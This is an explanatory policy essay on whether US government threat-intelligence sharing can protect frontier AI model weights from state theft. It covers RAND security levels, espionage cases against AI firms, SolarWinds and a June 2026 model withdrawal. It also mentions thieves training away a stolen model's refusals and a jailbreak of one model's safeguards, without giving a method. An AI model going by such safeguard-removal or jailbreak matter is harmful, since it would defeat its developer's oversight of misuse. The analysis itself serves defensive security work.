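# Can government threat intelligence sharing protect frontier AI model weights?

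## Model weights, threat intelligence and who shares it

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. They hold nearly everything the training produced, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, guard the weights for commercial reasons and because governments now see the models as a national security matter. Foreign intelligence services want the weights for the same reasons.

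Threat intelligence is information about attackers, including who they are, how they work, what tools they use and whom they target. Governments collect some of it by means no company has, such as intercepting foreign communications or recruiting agents abroad. In the United States, several agencies share part of what they learn with private firms. Whether this sharing could make weight theft less likely depends a good deal on what a thief has to take and how capable the thief is.

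### Why one copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organization RAND, explains why an attacker would target a developer's weights before its other assets. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, a huge body of data and unpublished techniques. The reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. An engineer can memorize the architecture, meaning the structure of the model before training, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights anyway. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), so the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Newer models overtook these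 long ago, but the gap between training and running costs is too wide to depend on the exact prices.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's machines. The thief can also train away the refusals the developer built in.

No one can undo the theft, either. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice for some time, and no one can be sure of finding every copy. RAND knew of one leak, or perhaps two, that had put a leading model permanently beyond its developer's control. It cited Meta's LLaMA, whose weights spread online in March 2023 after Meta had given them to researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. Neither leak required a foreign government to steal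 anything, but the LLaMA case shows how hard recovery is, because copies kept circulating after Meta asked websites to remove them.

Frontier model weights fill terabytes, and their size favors the defender. Moving one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about 93 days if the developer caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second. Such limits are a form of hardening, which makes theft more difficult whoever the attacker is. RAND also observes that most uses of the weights do not require anyone to read them in full, so a developer can put them behind interfaces that let staff and software use the model without copying it.

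Weight theft differs from distillation, though public discussion often conflates the two. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which requires no break-in. The distiller opens accounts, sends the model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The result approximates the original's abilities, and the distiller still has to do and pay for the training. The developer can see the questions arriving and cut them off. The White House was accusing China of industrial-scale distillation when it promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a commitment noted in The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Intelligence about suspicious customer accounts would do little to stop someone from copying the weights.

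### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should probably stop an attacker in the category with the same number.

| Attacker category | Rough scale of one operation | Level meant to stop it |
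|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, with existing attack infrastructure or access to the company | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level hacking organizations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover | SL4 |
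| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | SL5 |

The categories are points on a continuum. The same intelligence service might run an OC4 operation against one company and, if its political leaders cared enough, an OC5 operation with a hundred times the budget against another. A top-tier state here means a government that can run long, well-funded OC5 operations, combining hacking with recruited insiders and supply-chain tampering. RAND doubted that a company could reach SL5 without help from the national security community.

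RAND's scale is based on interviews with 32 experts, including six government security specialists and fourteen senior staff of frontier developers. They scored how feasible each kind of attack would be for each kind of attacker, and RAND averaged their answers, though most of them commented on fewer than half of the attacks. The levels are therefore informed judgments rather than measurements, which is probably the best anyone can do for operations that states keep secret. RAND considered only what developers can do for themselves, not government action, so the scale doesn't estimate how much a government warning would help.

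Developers seldom say which of RAND's security levels they meet. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most such commitments remain voluntary. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These targets do not show what security Google has achieved. Anthropic was more explicit about its limits. The "ASL-3" security standard it activated in May 2025 was meant to protect against most criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not against state programs that specifically target the company. That is roughly SL3 in RAND's terms, although the two standards do not match exactly.

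More recent statements describe security measures instead of levels. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarizes Financial Times reporting that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and screened off parts of its offices, that Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to watch for risks among its own staff, and that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building other employees cannot enter. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and OpenAI's board includes a former director of the National Security Agency. These steps suggest that the companies take the threat of recruited insiders seriously, but they do not let an outsider assign any of the companies a level. Hiring former officials also does not replace government intelligence, because they bring experience but generally lose access to current secret reporting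 when they leave government.

### Known cases of spying on AI companies

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed that a foreign state had stolen a frontier developer's weights. According to public charges and reporting, none of the three prominent cases of 2026 involves weights either. A theft could still have happened without becoming public. A careful thief leaves the original weights in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. A company that does discover one has reasons to keep quiet, and a government that learns of one through its own spying may classify the fact.

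The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, has the fullest court record. Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the evidence summarized in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. By around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer. They covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

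On August 20 the trial judge threw out all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stand. The judge then sentenced him to a year in prison less one day and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors have therefore proved theft, subject to that appeal, but not a link to a state. The Next Web reports that Google detected the copying itself and reported it. A government that had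 known about the job talks in China could in principle have warned Google about eighteen months before Ding left.

The OpenAI case has not come to trial. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, which officials described as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). A judge at first ordered the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, held without bail. Prosecutors had argued that he might flee, citing his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). That contact falls well short of showing that Saudi Arabia directed him. He has since been released on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors want the bond revoked, while his lawyer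 says he has complied with every condition and is not a flight risk (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, was allegedly a target of Chinese espionage, but the spying has not been established. On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that Chinese intelligence had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It said US intelligence officials believed that an executive linked to Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, had been passing information to Beijing. Huang then acknowledged to Nvidia's board that he had been intimate with the Megaspeed-linked executive, and the board opened an investigation, according to PBS News' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026). He resigned on November 12. China's foreign ministry calls the spying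 claim baseless, and Megaspeed says it is examining its own compliance with export controls, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *AI and spies* (2026). If the Times report is right, the case is a clear example of how a government can find out who an executive's acquaintance really works for when a company mostly cannot.

Simpler attempts seem to be routine. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so, as Constantin notes. It also warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they are hired.

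### Kinds of threat intelligence

Information about Ding's dealings in China would have helped in his case, but a list of malicious internet addresses would not, because he used his own login. "Threat intelligence" covers both sorts of information. It can be divided into four kinds, which differ most in how specific they are and how quickly they become outdated. The lifetimes given here are rules of thumb.

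Indicators are technical traces of an attacker that a machine can look for, such as an internet address, a domain or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Malware hidden in SolarWinds network software used a particular domain to reach its controllers. When investigators published that domain in December 2020, organizations around the world could immediately search their logs for it. An indicator is typically useful for blocking attacks for hours to weeks, because attackers can easily change addresses. After that, a company can still use it to find out whether an intruder was in its network last year.

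Attackers can't easily change their methods, so intelligence about those methods stays useful for months or years. In May 2023, a joint advisory from US and allied agencies described how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, moved through American infrastructure networks using administration tools built into Windows, which left little malware for scanners to find. A company can act on such a description only if it has staff for threat hunting, which means searching its own network for intruders that automatic defenses have missed.

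Governments also share strategic warnings about what a foreign government wants and how badly it wants it. In October 2023 the security chiefs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand appeared together in California to warn technology companies about Chinese theft of their work, including AI. A warning like this can stay valid for years and may persuade a board to spend money on security, but it doesn't identify a particular machine or person for the security team to investigate.

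The most specific kind of threat intelligence is victim notification, a direct warning to one organization that someone is targeting it or has already broken in. It loses its value once the intruder finishes. In September 2015 the FBI telephoned the Democratic National Committee to say that Russian hackers were in its network. The call went to a help-desk contractor who was not sure the caller was from the FBI, and intruders were still taking material the following spring. The time to act could be far shorter for model weights. If a thief has reached the files and nothing slows the transfer, a warning the next morning is too late.

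### Classified and unclassified sharing

An agency can share any of these in classified or unclassified form. Information is classified when the government judges that its release would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance (official approval after a background investigation) and a need to know may receive it, often in a secured room. They may not repeat it to uncleared colleagues, who may well be the engineers needed to act on it. Unclassified sharing, which ranges from public advisories to restricted notices for named companies, is much faster.

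Warnings that are shared faster contain less detail, because the details often reveal how the government got the information. Suppose an agency learns from an intercepted call that a foreign service is courting a particular engineer. The agency can name the engineer in a classified warning, but in an unclassified one it might say only that foreign services are approaching AI staff through recruiters, which the company had probably guessed. The usual compromise is a tearline, a version of a classified report from which the agency has removed sources and methods so that people without clearances can use it.

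### The main US agencies

Four American organizations matter most. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, so it has the best chance of detecting an operation while the attackers are still preparing it. It can give classified reports to people with security clearances and share indicators and attackers' methods in unclassified form. Its closest company partnerships are with defense contractors and the firms that supply their networks. The FBI investigates hacking and espionage inside the United States. It can notify victims, brief executives about a suspected approach and open a criminal case, as it did with Ding.

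The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian agency with no spies and no power of arrest. It can publish advisories, distribute indicators to companies in any sector and help victims respond, but it depends on other agencies to release secret intelligence to it. The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center analyzes malware and other digital evidence, and shares indicators, methods and notifications with defense contractors that join its program. A frontier developer would have to qualify as a contractor to take part.

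Other military investigators also work with technology companies. In *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that these investigators say they are helping firms guard against foreign spies, but that some executives describe the help as often one-sided.

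## The case that government warnings fill a gap companies cannot close

Some executives find official help one-sided, but leading developers have asked for more of it anyway, and so have former officials and several think tanks. They seldom set out their reasoning step by step. It comes down to three premises:

1. Top-tier states are trying to steal from frontier developers, or will before long.
2. Developers can't see such an operation coming, and a government sometimes can.
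3. A developer that received a warning would act on it in time.

If foreign states want to steal model weights, agencies can detect their operations in advance, and developers would act on a warning, then sharing intelligence should stop some thefts that would otherwise succeed. Supporters offer the most evidence for the first claim and much less for the second, and most of them assume the third.

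### Why states would target developers

On July 21, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held an open hearing on threats the country may face over the next 25 years, as part of a yearlong review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, according to the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told members that anyone in China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, also counted private companies among the targets, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn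 Congress* (2026). The concern crosses party lines, but the witnesses spoke mostly about motive, and Defense One's account includes no mention of an attempt to steal model weights.

*25 Years After 9/11*, the written testimony for that hearing by Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, provides more of a record. It describes Chinese cyber campaigns against American companies and universities as a way to skip the slow research phase of new technologies. The campaigns it names, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, hit telephone companies and infrastructure rather than AI developers. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that, a month before the hearing, witnesses told the House Select Committee on China that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

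Export controls give China a further reason to steal a model. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips, so Chinese companies struggle to assemble the computing power needed to train frontier models. Stealing a trained model would give them the result without that computing power. Anthropic (2025) therefore warned the White House that the theft of even one model could "significantly harm the entire export control regime".

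*A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* makes the broadest version of the case. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, presented it as testimony at a later House Intelligence Committee hearing, which the legislative news site Legis1 listed for September 2, 2026. He compared frontier developers with the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated even though it was hidden in the New Mexico desert. Today's AI staff travel, change jobs, publish research and work with outside contractors and cloud providers, which gives spies many more ways in.

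His examples are weaker than the comparison. He cited Linwei Ding's conviction for economic espionage, which the trial judge had thrown out less than two weeks before the hearing. He also cited distillation, which doesn't involve taking a model's weights.

Still, the premise probably holds. China has the motive and has run comparable operations against other industries. A developer that waits for proof that someone has tried to steal its weights may get it only after the theft has succeeded.

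### What only a government can see

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a policy research group, described the gap most plainly in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025). It argued that state cyber and espionage operations may be outgrowing what even the richest companies can counter alone, and that only governments have the legal authority, intelligence and reach across industries to protect AI developers. It didn't explain what these advantages amount to in practice, but they are fairly concrete.

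A company sees an attack only once it reaches the company's own systems or a supplier's. An intelligence agency that has broken into the attackers' network can watch them choose targets and prepare tools. Dutch intelligence reportedly had this kind of access to a Russian hacking group in 2014 and alerted the United States to the group's attack on the State Department. An American company that broke into a foreign intelligence service's computers just to observe would generally be committing a crime.

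Agencies also recruit human sources. An official inside a foreign ministry may know which technologies the leadership has told its spies to get, or the name of an engineer the spies are paying. A developer could not learn either from its own logs.

The government can also connect attacks on different companies. Suppose someone posing as a recruiter writes to one engineer at each of three rival developers. Each company sees one odd message and perhaps deletes it. The FBI could recognize a campaign, but only if all three companies report what they saw.

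Governments also have legal powers that companies lack. The FBI can get a court's permission to search an account or seize a server, and it can ask a foreign government to arrest someone. In 2018 Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had been cultivating an engineer at GE Aviation, and extradited him to the United States. GE cooperated with the FBI in the case.

The recruiter example shows why Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues for sharing in both directions. In a 2025 blog post, CSET argued that China could steal today's most advanced models, and that protecting them against states could take years because developers have to keep the models running for huge numbers of users they have no reason to trust. In the meantime, agencies can share what they know about attackers at low cost. Companies can in turn share what they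 see of attacks on their own systems and misuse of their models. CSET pointed out that Microsoft already works with OpenAI to monitor attack activity.

CSET also concedes that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it would expose sources or methods. It suggests that agencies could still pass on what they have learned from running secure facilities in those cases. That advice would help companies harden their defenses, but it would not warn them of threats. The concession matters because agencies are often most reluctant to release the intelligence that companies are least able to get for themselves.

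No one disputes that companies lack these means, but it's much harder to show that US agencies have used them to spot operations against AI developers. Neither Feith nor CSET gives an example of a government warning that stopped a theft of weights. Feith was describing the attackers when he told the committee that labs face "capabilities and intelligence that no private company can match". His statement supports the claim that developers are outmatched, but it doesn't show that US agencies can detect attacks in advance.

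Some of the supporters' requests suggest that the intelligence may not exist yet. IAPS wanted the White House to direct intelligence agencies to treat state efforts against the AI industry as a priority. McMaster told the July hearing that counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, had "lagged way behind". The White House has told national security agencies to help safeguard American AI, but as of July it had not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum research, according to Defense One. A new channel might therefore have little intelligence to share at first. Supporters would answer that agencies collect what they are asked to collect, and that a developer with a regular contact could tell them what to look for.

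### What the developers asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited advice on a national AI plan, and the replies show what companies wanted before the spying cases of 2026. OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic asked for classified intelligence. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) supported more threat sharing in general terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also favored sharing, but mainly for a different purpose.

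| Who asked | What for | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classified and unclassified channels to intelligence agencies, and faster security clearances for industry staff | Protecting developers from theft and tracking malicious use of models |
| OpenAI | Classified threat intelligence, within a voluntary partnership that gives companies a single "front door" to government | Countering state espionage and dangerous uses of models |
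| Google | "Expanded threat sharing with industry" | Disrupting attacks on AI and attackers' use of AI |
| Frontier Model Forum | Coordination among national security agencies to make information sharing easier | Testing models and managing national security risks |

Anthropic made the most detailed request. It wanted the channels to carry ordinary cyber threat intelligence as well as broader observations of foreign actors misusing models. It also proposed monitoring what adversaries can do by working regularly with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

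OpenAI cited Chinese economic espionage as a reason for the government to share classified intelligence, but it made the request as part of a larger deal. Companies would let the government learn about and test their models in return for intelligence, protection for the information they handed over, and relief from state AI laws. OpenAI separately complained that a facility clearance, which a company needs before it can do classified work on its premises, can take a year or longer. It wanted faster clearances so that it could build models for national security agencies, but they could also help it receive warnings.

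Anthropic and OpenAI clearly asked for government warnings about weight theft in their submissions. Google gave the subject one sentence in a twelve-page submission. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that the government has intelligence found nowhere else, but it was referring to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to testing models for those dangers. Citing the submissions as a united call for warnings about weight theft therefore overstates them.

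A developer's request for intelligence, even a clear one, is weak evidence that the developer would act on it. Asking takes little effort, but acting could mean locking researchers out of the weights, halting a training run or confronting a valued employee on evidence the company can't inspect. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued that AI companies invest too little in security against states and called this a market failure (IFP 2025). If that is right, the lack of a warning is only part of the problem. Some of the harm from a theft falls on the country rather than the company, so even a well-informed company may spend less on security than would be best for the country.

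A specific warning could still change a company's mind. A board that won't pay to guard against spies in general may act quickly when the FBI names a suspect or a compromised server. A general warning about Chinese interest in AI, which every frontier developer has heard many times, seems much less likely to prompt action.

### Feith's security compact

Feith's proposal deals with this problem more directly than the others because it doesn't rely on developers' goodwill. He called for a "durable government-industry security compact" with duties on both sides. The government would provide classified threat intelligence through lasting channels, coordinate incident response, and help with investigations and staff vetting. Developers would meet "serious standards" for monitoring, supplier security, incident response, and the accounts with the widest access. He didn't say who would set the standards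 or what would happen to a developer that fell short.

He also wanted the government to notice new targets sooner. A company crosses what he called a "counterintelligence threshold" when its technology becomes important enough that Chinese intelligence has every reason to acquire it. He argued that Washington has no systematic way to recognize that moment. Officials too often learn that a company matters when it wins a defense contract or suffers an intrusion.

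Under Feith's plan, a company past the threshold could get better threat intelligence, a named counterintelligence contact, voluntary security assessments and advice about foreign investors. Heavier obligations would come later, if the company took classified information or sensitive government contracts. A founder who received a suspicious foreign approach "should know whom to call" and should get useful help.

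Feith introduced the threshold for startups in fields such as quantum computing and fusion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already crossed it. In AI, the threshold is more useful for the companies around them, such as a small cloud provider that starts hosting a frontier model or a young firm whose new training method suddenly works. A foreign intelligence service may find these companies easier to infiltrate, and their security teams are less likely to have contacts in the FBI.

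Feith wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the effort with the FBI and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, asked whether a counterintelligence equivalent of 9/11 might be going unnoticed because "parochial agency interests" set strategy, according to the House Intelligence Committee. With so many agencies to coordinate, a warning meant for a developer could get stuck because one agency knows of the threat while another is responsible for talking to the company.

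### From warnings to joint defense

Some supporters think information alone would not be enough. A top-tier state can keep trying for years, and a developer that blocks one approach after a warning may still face others. The developer may also lack the skill to act on a warning. If an agency tells a company that a foreign service is somewhere in its network, the company still has to find and remove every intruder.

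Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, including RAND head Jason Matheny and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, described a wider role for government in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024). They wrote that governments know how to protect data, keep intruders out of buildings and vet people, and "on their good days" can also run complex counterintelligence investigations, sometimes across several countries. They expected companies with large data centers to look to governments for active defense as those sites became bigger targets.

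Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also thought developers might need help from intelligence and security agencies to meet RAND's security levels, especially SL4 and SL5. No company had reached even SL3 when he wrote, though Anthropic has since adopted protections roughly comparable to it.

Joint threat hunting is the form of help closest to a warning. IAPS proposed a trial for AI developers based on existing government programs that put sensors on critical infrastructure networks. In such a program, the company lets a sensor record its network traffic. Analysts compare the traffic with what the government knows about attackers, including classified indicators, and tell the company where to look. This lets the government use secrets it would never hand over, which avoids part of the problem CSET conceded. A later IAPS memo urged agencies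 to offer voluntary threat detection to the infrastructure that houses frontier weights, and to test advanced security measures with industry, according to PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft*.

Testing could also go well beyond a single network. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Sella Nevo published by IFP, calls for a national program covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Nevo, who led the RAND study that defined the security levels, wants the tools ready before anyone urgently needs them, even if developers don't install all of them at once. Government agencies could use the tools on models they receive from companies, or companies could adopt them directly, though IFP leaves open whether that would be voluntary. The work would help even if intelligence agencies never detected a particular plot.

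Staff vetting depends on intelligence. A developer can check a candidate's references and criminal record, but it can't search classified files for contacts with a foreign intelligence service. A single check at hiring would miss people whose loyalties change later, so a useful system would have to keep checking. Ding was already at Google when he discussed a job with a Chinese company. Feith wanted such security measures to protect civil liberties and openness. Zelikow and colleagues noted that AI talent is scarce and comes from many countries, and that enough of these people must believe the work makes more than one country safer. If vetting turned into suspicion of foreign-born researchers, developers could lose people they need.

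Joint defense would reduce the work of a developer's own security team, because agency staff would do some of the hunting and checking. The government would have more to do, since it would have to supply enough skilled people and keep them on the job between crises. Developers would also have to let some outsiders close to the systems that hold their weights, and a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit those outsiders too.

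## The case that warnings add little or cost too much

Some people who accept that foreign states want model weights still doubt that government warnings are a good way to protect them. One objection is that developers would do better to put the money and attention into making the weights hard to steal. Another is that working closely with intelligence agencies exposes a company and its users to the government, and that the warnings don't justify that exposure.

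### Hardening first

A warning helps only if an agency notices the operation, identifies the target, gets permission to release something useful and reaches someone who can act, all before the weights are stolen. A cap on outgoing traffic doesn't depend on any of these steps. To illustrate with invented numbers, if agencies noticed a third of operations, could send a usable warning about half of those, and reached a company that acted in time with half of those warnings, then warnings would stop one operation in twelve.

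Shared intelligence is also likely to be weakest against top-tier states. Indicators describe past attacks, and a well-funded state can rent new servers and write new malware for each target, so a scanner has nothing to match. It can also break in through flaws that nobody else has found, and RAND advises developers to expect capable attackers to hold several of these at a time. Descriptions of attackers' methods don't help much when no defender has seen the method, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

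From SL3 upward, RAND assumes that the attacker already has access or abilities the developer doesn't know about. The developer should gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, because a forgotten copy elsewhere defeats every other control, and then cut the number of people with access to the weights. At SL4, hardware rather than software enforces the critical limits, including how fast data can leave. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the processor protects the weights even while using them, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine still can't read them. At SL5, all weights except the copies that serve users stay on a network with no outside connection.

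RAND also recommends independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the layers were fully independent and a thief had an even chance of getting through each, he would get through four one time in 16 and eight one time in 256. Real layers are rarely that independent, because one bribed administrator may have access to several. Cutting the number of people with access therefore matters as much as adding layers.

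Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They disagreed just as strongly about limits on output. They overwhelmingly agreed on confidential computing, but in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for production use. RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time, and some of the experts thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. If they are right, hardening alone won't be enough, and a developer would want any warning it could get.

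Experts also don't consistently put hardening first when asked to compare. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank the most important areas of AI security. Information and incident sharing came second, confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The ranking is only loosely about warnings, since "sharing" includes lessons that companies exchange among themselves, and the list covers AI security in general. Still, RAND's Nevo, a leading advocate of hardening, is one of the paper's senior authors, so he evidently doesn't see hardening and sharing as competing priorities.

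Warnings and hardening may well help each other. A warning will almost certainly arrive too late if thieves can take the weights within hours, but if a traffic cap stretches the theft to months, even a slow agency might warn the developer in time. The case for hardening is therefore most convincing as a claim about what to do first. A developer that hasn't limited who can copy its weights probably gains more from setting those limits than from a new channel to the NSA.

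### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds hack is the best-known evidence that a state can get past both indicators and government sensors. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence hid malware in updates to Orion, SolarWinds's network management program. They tested a harmless change in October 2019 and distributed the malicious version between March and June 2020. The hack compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to The Washington Times (2021). EINSTEIN, the government's intrusion detection system, didn't flag it, and neither the NSA nor US Cyber Command found it, Route Fifty (2021) reported. The security firm FireEye discovered the hack in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network.

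In an interview carried by WGBH (2020), Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, said the hackers had attacked the firm from internet addresses that had appeared in no other incident it knew of. A list of known bad addresses would therefore have missed them. The addresses were also all inside the United States, where, as Mandia understood it, the NSA doesn't collect. Any foreign intelligence service can rent American servers, so others could exploit the same gap as the SolarWinds hackers.

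Finding the malware took unusual skill. FireEye's investigators checked thousands of computers and could trace the intrusion only as far back as a SolarWinds server, where they found nothing wrong. They then took apart an update containing more than 18,000 files and read the code. Mandia said most companies couldn't have done this. Breaking Defense's *Why Was The SolarWinds Campaign So Difficult to Detect?* (2021) reported that nearly 100 specialists were involved.

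A firewall blocking all outgoing internet connections, a fairly ordinary form of hardening, would have neutralized this malware. CISA agreed with this in reply to questions from Senator Ron Wyden, and said it had seen it happen on victims' networks. The agency's acting director added that the measure doesn't work against every kind of intrusion and may be impractical for some agencies, according to CyberScoop. Frontier developers have a similar problem because, although they can seal off the machines that store weights, the machines that answer users' questions have to send something out.

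People who favor sharing can reply that one case doesn't establish a pattern. An agency that quietly stops a theft has good reason not to announce it, while a failure on this scale leads to Senate hearings, so the public record makes warnings look worse than they are. Nobody outside the agencies can say how much worse. Commercial defenses failed too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the hackers seem to have tested their malware against all the major commercial detection products, which missed it for more than seven months.

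SolarWinds is also an argument for more sharing. Before FireEye's discovery, the Justice Department and two security firms, Volexity and Palo Alto Networks, had each noticed odd behavior on servers running Orion, but none had found the cause. If they had shared what they saw, they might have found it months earlier. The indicators published after the discovery also helped other victims look for the malware. Sharing can help, but a developer can't count on the government to detect an attack by a top-tier state in time to warn it, so it needs defenses that work without a warning.

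### Getting close to intelligence agencies

The other objection would apply even if warnings worked well. Agencies that protect companies from spies also do their own spying, and the two jobs can conflict. Suppose the NSA has broken into a foreign hacking group's computers and sees the group preparing to attack a developer. A warning might lead the developer to block the attack in a way that reveals the NSA's access. The agency might reasonably decide to keep watching without warning the developer, who would then bear the risk.

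The same conflict arises over software flaws. The NSA found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and reportedly used it for more than five years, telling Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the hacking tool built on it. Unknown people published the tool in April 2017. The next month, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. The NSA has said that it reports more than 90% of the serious flaws it finds, but not how long it uses them first. Spying priorities can also shape government spending. In the years before the SolarWinds hack, the US government spent tens of billions of dollars on offensive cyber capabilities, according to the Deccan Herald.

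Secrecy makes these choices hard to challenge. A company usually can't check the evidence behind a classified warning, and the public can't find out whether the company changed its hiring or products in response to a warning. An employee who loses access to the weights because of secret intelligence may never learn what the accusation was or have a chance to answer it.

A company that depends on an agency for warnings has a reason not to anger the government, which has many ways to apply pressure. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, argues that without common standards each developer has to negotiate with Washington alone. Its example is Anthropic, which the Defense Department labeled a "supply-chain risk" in 2026 after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Because the NSA is part of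 the Defense Department, a developer in a similar dispute would have to wonder whether the agency's warnings would continue.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 the government showed how much power it already had. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small group of partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic.

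*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and a source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to do so. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. The company cut off all users because it couldn't check their nationality.

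Officials blame Anthropic for the controls. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that another official told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of begging. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos.

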